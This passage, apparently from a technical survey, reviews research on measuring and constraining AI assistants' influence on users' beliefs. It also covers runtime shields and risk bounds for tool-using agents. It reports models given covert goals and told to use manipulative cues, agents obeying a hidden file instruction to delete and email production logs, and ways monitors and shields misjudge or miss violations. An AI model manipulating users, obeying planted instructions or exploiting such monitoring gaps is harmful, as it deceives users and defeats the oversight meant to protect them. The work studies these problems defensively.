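Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about manipulative language with a different design. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, they tested the company's model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, covering public policy, investment and health supplements.

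The study randomly assigned participants to three groups. In one, the model had a covert goal and an explicit instruction to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In another, it had the covert goal but was told not to deceive and had no instruction to manipulate. The third group turned over cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to an AI. This is a demanding comparison because the cards can also persuade people, so an AI that does no better than the cards may still have changed beliefs.

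Akbulut and colleagues measured belief and behaviour separately. For belief, they counted how many people strengthened a view that was neutral or already agreed with the AI's goal, and how many reversed an opposing one. For behaviour, they recorded commitments in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and commitments of money, such as donating or investing part of a bonus.

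| Topic | Strengthened belief | Reversed belief | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More often with AI | More often with AI | More often with AI | No detectable difference |
| Investment | More often with AI, most with explicit instruction | More often with AI | No detectable difference | More often with AI |
| Health | Less often with AI that had no explicit instruction | More often with explicit instruction | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

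The health results may reflect the cards more than the model. The cards for that topic were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as user reviews, and participants found the model repetitive.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative cue when it had been told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had not. The model had about the same effect on beliefs and behaviour either way. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the model's favour, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. A monitor that counted cues would therefore rank many conversations wrongly.

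The cues are also difficult to detect. The language model that Akbulut and colleagues used as a judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but only 57.3% of the time on a set chosen to include difficult ones.

### When people act without changing their beliefs

Behaviour is easier to observe than belief because it can leave a record, such as a signature or a payment, but a monitor cannot simply use behaviour in place of belief. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked to people in Britain about real petitions, which the people could then sign with their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, persuasive conversations raised the share who signed, compared with neutral ones, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

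The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, neither distinguishable from zero. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for signatures.

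These correlations compare whole groups, only 15 in one case and 8 in the other, so they could have missed a moderate relation. All eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which leaves little variation to explain. The results do not show that an individual's beliefs and actions are unrelated.

A plausible reason for the mismatch is that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the effect on signing was mostly among those who already did. Someone who rates a cause at 90 both before and after a conversation shows no belief shift, yet the conversation may be why they signed. An invariant meant to protect people from being pushed into actions would have to cover the action as well as the belief.

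Donations are one measure, and they cost participants a little money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with a professional canvasser, or with an AI about a neutral topic. Compared with the neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

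A donation record reliably shows that someone gave money, but not why. The donor may have come to think the charity is effective, or may have felt awkward about keeping the whole bonus. The stakes were also low, and giving away part of an unexpected £1 may be weak evidence of how someone would decide about savings or medical treatment.

### Sincere answers and lasting changes

Participants who rate the same statement before and after reading an argument can guess what the researchers are looking for. If they adjust their answers to fit, their ratings change even though their beliefs may not have. This is called a demand effect. Wu and colleagues marked each participant's first rating on the scale when asking for the second, which makes deliberate changes easier to interpret but also reminds people that a change is possible.

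To reduce this problem, Shen and colleagues added unrelated questions and asked participants to describe in their own words what had influenced them. Having the control group discuss a neutral topic with an AI accounts for the effects of chatting and of answering twice, but people who have just heard a case for a policy can still guess the study's purpose more easily than the control group can. Akbulut's one-sided cards provide a better comparison in this respect because both groups receive arguments. Making people pay for their answer, as with donations, also discourages them from expressing agreement they don't mean.

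Asking people whether someone misled them is a poor substitute. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' factual claims in the policy conversations that made up the rest of their preprint. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). A complaint button would therefore miss many false but convincing answers.

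A later survey can show whether a change lasts. PUPPET measured beliefs only right after the conversation, so the shifts it found may not have lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, a median of 10 months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

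Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the remaining 1.9 points are hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. Their survey also shows that a monitor's verdict depends on when beliefs are measured. If an invariant allowed an average shift of at most 5 points, a monitor would return "violated" on the day of the conversation and "satisfied" 10 months later. Someone who voted or bought shares in the meantime would have acted on the belief while it was still strong.

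### Populations and individuals

Predictions from text can be much more accurate for groups than for individuals. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims that persuaders made in each conversation. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average count explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. In PUPPET, the best predictions of individual shifts explained about 21%. The two figures come from different experiments and measures, but much of the gap is expected, because differences in personality, mood and slider use largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of people.

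An operator could use this to monitor an assistant as a whole. It could survey 1,000 users who discussed a topic with the assistant and 1,000 users assigned at random to a neutral version. If individual shifts vary as much as in PUPPET, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

22.4 × √(2/1,000) ≈ 1.0 point.

An average effect of 3 points would be clearly detectable, but nobody could tell which users' beliefs the assistant had changed. The survey should reach users through a channel the assistant does not control, so that the assistant cannot influence the answers. People who decline to answer may differ from those who take part.

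A baseline from one population may not apply to another. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in India differed from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but committed to action more often. An operator that set its limits using British data could misjudge the same assistant in India.

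Averages can also hide large shifts in the beliefs of the people an invariant is meant to protect. If an assistant moves half its users up by 20 points and the other half down by 20, the average shift is zero. In the alarm example, 50 of 1,000 people shift by 20 points, which raises the average by only 1 point. That increase is no larger than the survey's standard error, so the operator would probably not notice it.

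## Writing checkable constraints on people's beliefs

An operator can survey its users to estimate how much an assistant changes their beliefs on average, but it still has to decide which changes to forbid. A rule against changing anyone's beliefs would forbid teaching. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it didn't change what students believe. A rule against manipulating anyone would permit this software, but a monitor can't read manipulation directly from a log or sensor, so a designer first has to define it in terms that the monitor can check.

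### Accounts of manipulation

Many accounts define manipulation by how the influence works, regardless of how much a belief changes. Akbulut and colleagues call influence manipulative if it deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people "authentically endorse their new beliefs".

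Philosophers disagree about the details of what counts as manipulation, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues summarise several of their views. Noggle describes three common accounts, on which manipulation bypasses reason, tricks its target or applies pressure. Susser and colleagues define it as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. On Baron's account, people can manipulate without intending to if they pursue an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it.

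All of these have awkward cases. Graphic pictures of the harm from smoking may work without giving anyone new information, yet they don't clearly manipulate people. A guilt trip seems manipulative, though its target may see exactly what is happening. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) therefore treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

To apply these accounts, a monitor would need information about how the person reasoned, what they noticed or what the agent was aiming at. A transcript doesn't directly show any of this, so a designer may prefer a narrower constraint that software might be able to check.

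### No false statements

The simplest candidate constraint is that the agent must not state anything false. To check this, a monitor needs the agent's text, which it usually has, and an independent record of the facts, which it often lacks. For example, it can check a stated fund fee against the fund's price list, but not a forecast of next year's return.

This constraint allows true statements that mislead. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. An assistant could similarly sell risky shares by mentioning only the years they rose. Read literally, the constraint also forbids a bedtime story about a talking bear. A designer can exempt fiction, but then the monitor has to judge whether the reader will take the text as fiction.

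### No undisclosed aim

Under this constraint, an agent may try to persuade people only if it discloses its aims to them. The monitor needs information about both the agent's aims and what the agent disclosed. The operator can read an aim that is stated in its own instructions, as in the PUPPET experiment, but an aim that the agent acquired in training may not be written down anywhere.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues distinguish incentives from intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training, and it has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective. A system may never act on an incentive, and the researchers found no consensus on how to measure intent.

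An assistant can satisfy this constraint by telling a customer that it earns a commission, and still frighten the customer into buying. An agent helping plan a surprise party violates it by asking the guest of honour which evenings are free without saying why.

### No shift beyond what the evidence warrants

Bayes' rule gives one definition of a warranted shift. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that a fund will beat a savings account over ten years. The assistant cites a study whose result is twice as likely if the fund will win as if it won't. The rule is

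new odds = old odds × Pr(evidence | true) / Pr(evidence | false).

The odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. If the customer ends at 90%, the shift is 23 points too large. The same study should move a customer who started at 20% only to 33%. A monitor therefore needs both of the customer's ratings, everything the customer read on the subject between them, and an agreed value for the likelihood ratio, which nobody has for most questions that people ask an assistant.

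A warranted belief can still lead to harm. An assistant might give a recovering gambler sound evidence that a betting site pays out quickly, and the gambler might believe it as firmly as the evidence warrants and start betting again. Conversely, someone who reads one good review and becomes certain they will enjoy a film has gone beyond the evidence, but at worst they will waste an evening.

### No shift the person would reject on reflection

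This constraint comes closest to authentic endorsement. The monitor needs the person's considered judgement, which may depend on when the person is asked. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob now wants the system never to show them, even if he were to become a believer, but as a believer he would want it always to show them. If the monitor asks him only after he has become a believer, he approves, so the constraint allows the harm.

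Asking beforehand can fail too. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that followed his original wish would encourage him to pursue a life he would later reject.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose judgement counts. Five of them show the range of problems:

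| Whose judgement counts | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system should keep him one |
| The person at the end | Converting Bob counts as a success, because he approves afterwards |
| The person at each moment | Bob's first exposure scores −100 and each later one +100, so conversion pays from the third exposure |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help people improve on that path, and may still push Derek into poetry |
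| Every version of the person that could come about | Only doing nothing is acceptable in Bob's case |

The last objective requires that every possible version of the person be at least as satisfied with the system as without it. It avoids choosing between the two Bobs, but it gives a veto to any version of a person, however strange.

Even without such a veto, a constraint based on reflection can forbid harmless truths. For example, someone who learns that their favourite café's homemade cake comes from a packet may, on reflection, wish that nobody had told them.

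### What the person would otherwise have believed

A limit on how far an agent may shift beliefs also needs a baseline. The agent's effect on person i is

effectᵢ = bᵢ(with the agent) − bᵢ(without the agent),

where b is the person's final rating. A monitor can observe only one of the two terms.

A person's initial rating is a poor substitute for the rating they would have given without the assistant. Suppose markets crash, and over the next month people without the assistant lower their ratings of risky investments by 15 points, while otherwise similar people with the assistant lower theirs by only 5. A before-and-after check would show that the assistant's users became more cautious, even though the assistant left their ratings 10 points higher than they would have been.

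Random assignment gives an estimate of the average effect, but it can't reveal the individual effects, however large the groups are. Suppose everyone starts at 50. In the comparison group, half the people end at 40 and half at 60. In the assistant's group, half end at 60 and half at 80. The average effect is 20 points, and at least two explanations fit:

- The assistant raised everyone's final rating by 20 points.
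- It raised the rating of people who would have ended at 40 by 40 points, and had no effect on those who would have ended at 60.

The survey results are the same in both cases. If the invariant is that the assistant must not move anyone by more than 30 points, the results can't show whether the assistant violated it.

Someone also has to define "without the agent". For a recommender system, Carroll, Chan and colleagues list random recommendations, posts in date order, a competitor's system and no platform at all as possible baselines. Choosing a baseline is partly political. If people would have become more polarised without the system, a system that keeps their views moderate has influenced them, and a rule against any departure from the baseline would forbid that influence.

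### Building a baseline into training

Some researchers use a baseline to train the system rather than to monitor it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on past choices to predict how users' preferences would change under a recommender and under a random feed. During training, they reward the recommender for items that users would also have liked under their initial preferences or under the preferences a random feed would have produced.

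With simulated users, a recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 by users' current preferences but −1.09 by the preferences they would have had with a random feed. When trained with the extra terms, it scored 5.28 and 4.57, respectively. A random feed also influences people, so using one only approximates having no recommender.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the agent's incentive to change beliefs. They call beliefs and preferences "delicate state", meaning that it is hard to specify which values are good and easy to cause harm by changing them deliberately. In training, an action a earns the reward

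U(a, Z_default),

where Z_default is how the delicate state would have developed under a default action.

The paper illustrates this with an agent that wants an ice cream. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The new objective scores the agent as if the person it pushed were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will take the short path. By analogy, an investment assistant would get no credit for sales it made by changing a customer's view of risk.

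The assistant might still change that view as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be bad. In their recommendation experiment, simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so preferences drifted even under random recommendations. For effects beyond one step, experiments alone can't identify the quantity the method needs, so designers have to rely on a simulator or further assumptions. Training of this kind may make violations rarer, but a monitor still has to check whether one has occurred.

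### People outside the conversation

An agent that sends emails or publishes posts influences people who never agreed to a survey. A monitor can check an email for false statements and undisclosed aims before the agent sends it. Checking a limit on belief shifts would require measuring the recipients' beliefs before and after they read the email, but the monitor has no earlier ratings from them, and its only later evidence is whatever replies they send.

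Comparison groups also work less well when readers talk to people in them. If an agent's posts raise readers' ratings by 10 points, and their conversations raise the comparison group's ratings by 5, the survey finds a difference of only 5. Assigning whole towns or workplaces to each group reduces this effect, but the operator needs many towns or workplaces for a precise estimate. A survey about one topic may also miss wider damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that manipulative AI-generated content could erode public trust in information systems.

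### Slow change over many sessions

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes how small harms add up on social media. One session of scrolling may keep someone from doing the laundry, but over time they can lose years. Beliefs could shift in the same way. If an invariant allows a shift of 5 points per session and an assistant shifts a user's belief by 1 point each time, every session passes, but after 40 sessions the total shift could be 40 points.

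The follow-up survey by Hackenburg and colleagues showed that beliefs also tend to drift back. If each session added 1 point and 5% of the accumulated shift faded between sessions, the total would level off at about 20 points (1 ÷ 0.05). An operator could measure the actual total by keeping a random group of users on a neutral version for the whole period and comparing their beliefs with those of other users. The comparison becomes less reliable if people who dislike the assistant stop using it.

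Limiting how far ahead a system plans doesn't reliably prevent slow influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues explain that a system trained over short periods can't learn influence that takes many steps, but it may learn to use clickbait, which is rewarded immediately. Training over longer periods can reveal that clickbait loses users' trust, but it also gives the system time to learn gradual influence.

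### The cost of asking people what they believe

Measuring beliefs requires collecting people's views on subjects such as money, health and politics. Those records could also help someone manipulate the people surveyed, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite work on how detailed commercial data makes consumers more vulnerable to tailored influence. An operator needs only a random sample to check a limit on the average effect, and a separate organisation could run the survey and return group averages. A limit for each individual would require ratings from everyone, and those ratings would still lack a baseline.

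Asking people a question can also change how they answer. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that asking people whether an AI system changed their behaviour may predispose them to say yes. A question about risky investments may also prompt a customer to consider buying some. An operator can estimate this effect by asking a random half of users before the conversation and everyone afterwards. If the two halves' final ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the earlier question affected the ratings.

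### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems, but its test concerns decisions rather than beliefs. Article 5, in the copy published by INNOQ, covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". These systems must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, all the conditions must be met, including actual or reasonably likely harm.

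A belief shift is therefore neither sufficient nor clearly necessary to violate the ban. An assistant that raises a customer's rating by 40 points without affecting any decision doesn't seem to violate it. An assistant might violate it by frightening a committed supporter into a ruinous donation, even if the supporter's opinion of the cause stays the same.

The words "objective, or the effect" suggest that a regulator could rely on evidence of what a system was for, such as its instructions, without measuring how far it distorted behaviour. The harm need only be reasonably likely. But whether someone made a decision they "would not otherwise have taken" is a counterfactual question, so the baseline problem applies here too. Since the article also covers groups, a randomised comparison of people's decisions seems relevant. The clause sets no numerical threshold for "materially" or "appreciably".

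The word "purposefully" leaves open whose purpose counts. *Manipulation and the AI Act* suggests that one could infer an AI system's intent from the intentions of its designers or user, the purpose of the product, or the system's foreseeable effects. An operator's own measurements of users could count as evidence of purpose only if intent were inferred from foreseeable effects.

### Warning people about the tactics in use

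An alarm can alert people to what the agent is doing and let them respond, without waiting for a measured belief shift. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 488 people in the United States, who asked for advice from an agent with a harmful hidden aim. The agent, adapted from the one in PUPPET, ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

A control group of 250 participants used an ordinary chat window. After the chatbot's third reply, the other 238 saw a warning that it could be manipulative. They also saw tags on replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and could open an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

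| Measure | No warnings | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief shift towards the agent's aim | 15.30 points | 3.30 points |
| Standard deviation of the shift | 25.00 points | 22.59 points |
| Average confidence shift | 11.15 points | 10.73 points |
| Trust in the agent's good intentions, from 1 to 7 | 5.02 | 3.51 |

The warned group shifted 12 points less, a reduction of 78%. Because assignment was random, the warnings probably caused the difference, although a demand effect may account for part of it.

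The percentage is less certain than the 12-point difference because every group used the agent. Participants chose from the topics on which they had given their lowest belief and confidence ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. If this accounted for 3 points of the rise in each group, the agent's own effect was 12.3 points without warnings and 0.3 points with them, so the warnings removed nearly all of it.

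The warnings did not protect everyone equally. If the shifts were normally distributed, about 23% of warned participants still moved at least 20 points towards the agent's aim, compared with 43% of unwarned participants. Some of that movement probably reflects inconsistent use of the slider. Smith and colleagues also classified all 1,927 messages from the warned group, including those written before the notice. Users did not push back in 40.5% of these messages and challenged the agent's motives in only 4.6%.

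The alarm also had information that a deployed monitor would lack, because the agent chose its tactic and aim before writing each reply and the interface displayed that plan. Smith and colleagues tried to infer the tactics from the text instead. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two researchers labelled 100 replies, and their agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49. A language model's agreement with them was at most 0.11.

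The experiment therefore tests how people respond to accurate warnings, not whether a monitor can produce them. No participant received false warnings about an honest agent, so the experiment can't rule out that a less accurate alarm would reduce belief shifts partly by making people ignore good advice.

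## How coarse state descriptions hide hazardous states

A rating from 0 to 100 reduces everything a customer thinks about risky investments to one number. Two customers may both answer 60 even though one has savings to spare and the other would be investing next month's rent. Every invariant relies on an abstraction function that makes this kind of reduction, and that function can merge safe states with hazardous ones.

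### Mixed abstract states

An abstract state is a group of process states that have the same values for the chosen variables. It is mixed if some of its members are safe and others are hazardous. A monitor can return "undecided" for a mixed state, but the software that releases or holds the agent's action still has to treat every member of that state alike.

Suppose an agent asks to delete a file. Its firm considers this safe if the file is in a test folder. If the file is in a production folder, deleting it is safe only if it has a backup and its owner has confirmed the request.

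| State | Folder | Backup | Owner's confirmation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test | Yes | Yes | Safe |
| 2 | Test | Yes | No | Safe |
| 3 | Test | No | Yes | Safe |
| 4 | Test | No | No | Safe |
| 5 | Production | Yes | Yes | Safe |
| 6 | Production | Yes | No | Hazardous |
| 7 | Production | No | Yes | Hazardous |
| 8 | Production | No | No | Hazardous |

If a designer keeps only some of these facts, one state description may cover both safe and hazardous states. Labelling every such mixed description unsafe over-approximates the hazards, so the monitor blocks all hazardous deletions but also some safe ones. If the designer labels them all safe instead, which under-approximates the hazards, no safe deletion is blocked but some hazardous ones are allowed.

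| Facts kept | Mixed groups | Safe states blocked if mixed groups count as unsafe | Hazardous states allowed if mixed groups count as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | {1, 3, 5, 7} and {2, 4, 6, 8} | 5 | 3 |
| Backup and confirmation | {2, 6}, {3, 7} and {4, 8} | 3 | 3 |
| Folder | {5, 6, 7, 8} | 1 | 3 |
| Folder and backup | {5, 6} | 1 | 1 |
| All three | None | 0 | 0 |

The folder alone gives fewer errors than backup and confirmation together, so a description with more variables is not necessarily better. A single variable for "in production, and either the backup or the confirmation is missing" would give no errors. The error counts also give each of the eight states equal weight, regardless of how often it occurs. If nearly all requests came from state 5, a monitor that kept only the folder and blocked mixed groups would reject almost all of them, but the table would still count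 this as one error.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates that allow or block an agent's tool calls. Ray proves that, for a single decision, more detailed information never worsens the best achievable trade-off between blocking safe calls and missing violations, though it may not improve the trade-off if the added detail is unrelated to the violation. Ray's guarantees for exact gates hold only relative to a fixed list of predicates, or true-or-false facts. A gate that receives the folder and the backup status, but not whether the deletion was confirmed, can therefore enforce its rule perfectly and still let an unconfirmed deletion through.

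### Variables that follow the hazard

Over-approximation can block far more when software also checks future states. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) compute shields, filters that permit only actions from which a system can stay safe. They divide the state space into a grid and mark a cell unsafe if any part of it touches a hazard. They then mark every cell in which no action is certain to avoid the marked cells, and repeat this step until no new cells are marked.

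In an example from Brorholt and colleagues, a point circles a disc-shaped obstacle without ever hitting it. On a grid of 16 square cells, the unsafe marking spreads from the centre until it covers every cell. A finer grid could solve the problem, but the software would have more cells to process. The researchers instead describe the point by its angle and its distance from the centre. The distance doesn't change as the point circles, so the marking doesn't spread and a coarse grid is enough.

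Recording a firm's bank balance to the cent instead of in steps of 10,000 creates many more abstract states, but most of them will still include both safe and hazardous real-world states if the description leaves out pending payments.

### A risk bound computed from logs

A designer rarely has a complete table of states with the right labels. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses logs of earlier runs to bound the probability that an agent causes irreversible harm during a task. The method calculates what the worst possible agent could do within the permitted actions, whereas ProbGuard forecasts how runs usually continue.

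1. Engineers choose the predicates, such as "the agent has write permission". Software computes their values from the transcript, which gives the abstract state. The actions are types of tool call, plus HALT, which hands control to a person.
2. For each pair of abstract state and action, software counts how often each next state followed in the logs. It uses a number of observations n that the engineers fixed before looking at the data.
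3. Software surrounds each estimate with a set of probabilities that the data can't rule out. If a pair has too few observations, the set contains every distribution over the outcomes that the engineers consider possible.
4. Software calculates the highest probability of harm that any permitted sequence of actions could cause under any probabilities in these sets.
5. If this probability exceeds a chosen budget, the software forbids more actions in particular states until it no longer does. A shield that permits only HALT always meets the budget, although it is useless.

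The size of each set in step 3 is

β = √[ (2/n) × ln((2ᵐ − 2) r / δ) ],

where m is the number of possible next states, r is the number of pairs to estimate, and δ is the accepted probability that any of the sets misses the truth. β limits the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. With two possible outcomes, 100 pairs, 4,000 observations and δ = 0.05, β is 0.064. Raising one probability lowers the other by the same amount, so each can be off by 0.032. If a call misfired in 12% of logged cases, the calculation has to allow for 15.2%.

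For step 4, let Rₖ(s) be the bound on the probability of harm within k more calls from state s. R is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after HALT. With no calls left, it is also 0 in every other state. Otherwise

Rₖ(s) = max over permitted actions of [ max over the allowed probabilities q of Σ q(s′) Rₖ₋₁(s′) ].

Suppose the only permitted call other than HALT has at most a 0.5% chance of causing harm and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. The probability of harm over ten calls is then at most 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%, which is just within a budget of 5%.

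With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the logs, the bound holds for every agent that stays within the shield. A firm can therefore replace the language model without recalculating the bound, as long as the tools, permissions and environment stay the same.

### The assumptions behind the bound

Baheri and Wei assume that the abstract state is Markov, so given the current abstract state and action, the rest of the transcript carries no further information about the next abstract state. They also assume that unsafe states are permanent, that HALT is always safe, and that the environment responds the same way whichever model sends the call.

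The assumption about HALT fails in the earlier example where a firm misses payroll unless its agent claims a prepayment that day. Engineers must also list every possible outcome of each call, because omitting one invalidates the bound. Including an impossible outcome only loosens the bound. The predicates must have correct values too. Ray points out that software can check exactly whether the day's transfers exceed a cap, but needs a fallible classifier to decide whether an email contains personal data.

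### No unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 cells where they knew the true probabilities. They simulated 100 datasets at each of two sizes, and the true worst-case risk stayed below the calculated bound in all of them. With 12,000 logged episodes, the bound averaged 7.4% and the true risk 0.8%, so the shield was more cautious than necessary.

They then built a file-system sandbox with four predicates: whether the agent is in the protected directory, has write permission, has obtained confirmation, and has already issued a destructive call. The agent's task was to make a change in production after obtaining confirmation. It could cause harm by giving itself write access there without confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting data elsewhere and then sending a message.

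The 4,000 logged episodes came from a competent scripted agent that never took either route. A simpler method that treated the logged frequencies as exact therefore gave these hazards zero probability and certified zero risk. An adversarial agent then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's method treats an action that the logs don't cover as maximally uncertain and blocks it if it could lead to harm. Their shield forbade about 4 of the 96 state-action pairs. A rule that forbade every pair with fewer than ten observations was also safe, but it forbade 77.

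In the main experiment, the scripted agent and six configurations of small Qwen2.5 language models ran 150 episodes each behind the same shield. In 39 of each agent's episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the shield, the share of episodes that ended in harm ranged from zero for the scripted agent to 84.7% for one of the models. With the shield, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm. At 95% confidence, the average rate of harm with the shield is below 0.29%, and each agent's rate is below 2%.

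The shield also helped the 3-billion-parameter model complete its task. This model tended to change permissions before asking for confirmation. When the shield blocked the change, the model often went back and got confirmation, which raised its success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%.

The experiment is good evidence that very different agents can't get around the shield within the sandbox. But Baheri and Wei define harm through the same predicates that the shield reads, so an agent that did damage that those predicates don't capture would not have counted as unsafe.

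### Deleting the confirmation predicate

If an abstraction merges states that behave differently, how the agent got there may still help predict what happens next. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this idea in a general test that removes whatever the current state can predict, then checks whether earlier observations help explain the remainder.

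Baheri and Wei applied a similar test to their logs. For each pair of abstract state and action, they compared how often each next state occurred after different previous states. With all four predicates, none of the 15 pairs with enough data showed a dependence on the previous state. They then deleted the predicate for confirmation, which merged histories with and without confirmation. After that, 4 of the 7 pairs with enough data showed a dependence on the previous state that the abstract state should have captured.

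They also measure the size of the dependence with η, the largest distance between the distributions of the next state after any two histories that share an abstract state and are followed by the same action. The distance is again the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If a call succeeds 60% of the time after one history and 51% after another, and otherwise fails, the distance is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

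A dependence of this size can shift at most η/2 of the probability from harmless outcomes to harmful ones in each step. Over T steps, it adds at most Tη/2 to the bound. The sandbox has T = 10:

| Description | Pairs with dependence | Measured η | 95th percentile of η in shuffled data | Added risk, Tη/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four predicates | 0 of 15 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Without confirmation | 4 of 7 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

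Both additions are far larger than the risk budget of 0.05. η would have to be at most 0.01 to keep the addition within the budget. The sandbox bound is therefore useful only if the four predicates make the process almost exactly Markov.

The true η could be smaller or larger than the measured value. Shuffling the previous states at random often produces values above 0.08, so the dependence measured with all four predicates may be due to chance. The measured value could also be too low, because the formula requires the largest difference between any two possible histories, while the test compares only previous states that appear in the logs. The result also depends on how much history the test considers. When Baheri and Wei added the previous action, the value for the description without confirmation rose from 0.18 to 0.63. The added risk would then be 3.15, which is useless as a limit on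 a probability. Yet the number of pairs with detectable dependence fell from four to two, because the test divided the same data among more histories.

### Why logs can't certify a set of predicates

Baheri and Wei conclude that their test "can refute a predicate set, never certify one". A clear dependence on history is evidence that the predicates are missing something. If the test finds no dependence, the logs may just contain too few cases, or the relevant event may have happened several steps earlier. The test also covers only actions that the logged agent took, and a careful agent may never have taken the dangerous ones.

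More data doesn't help if nobody recorded the relevant variable and it has no effect on the recorded ones. In the file deletion example, suppose the logs contain only the folder, the confirmation and whether the file still exists. After a confirmed deletion in production, the log shows "file absent" whether or not there was a backup. The next abstract state is the same every time, so the process passes the test even though some of the deletions destroyed the only copy.

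An unrecorded variable can also stay constant throughout the logs. If every log comes from a period when nightly backups worked, backup status can't create differences between histories, but the estimates may still be wrong once the backups stop.

### Splitting abstract states with counterexamples

Engineers who verify hardware and software can systematically improve an abstraction that is too coarse. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the problem with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The requirement is that the light always turns red again. An abstraction merges green and yellow into "go". Because green leads to yellow, the abstract model can step from "go" to "go" forever. This apparent violation is a spurious counterexample, because the real light can't behave that way.

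The method removes such errors in a loop:

1. Check the requirement in the abstract model. This model allows every run of the detailed model and possibly more, so if all its runs meet the requirement, the detailed model's runs do too.
2. If the check finds a violation, replay it in the detailed model. If the replay succeeds, report a real error.
3. If the replay gets stuck, split the abstract state where it did, and return to step 1.

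In the traffic light example, the replay reaches yellow and can't continue to another "go" state. *Correctness Kernels of Abstract Interpretations* (2009) calls a state like yellow a dead end. Green is a "bad" state because it permits the step the replay needed, although the replay isn't in green at that point. Putting yellow and green in separate abstract states removes the spurious violation. Larger abstract states may also contain irrelevant states, which are neither dead ends nor bad, and how the split assigns them can determine whether another round of refinement is needed.

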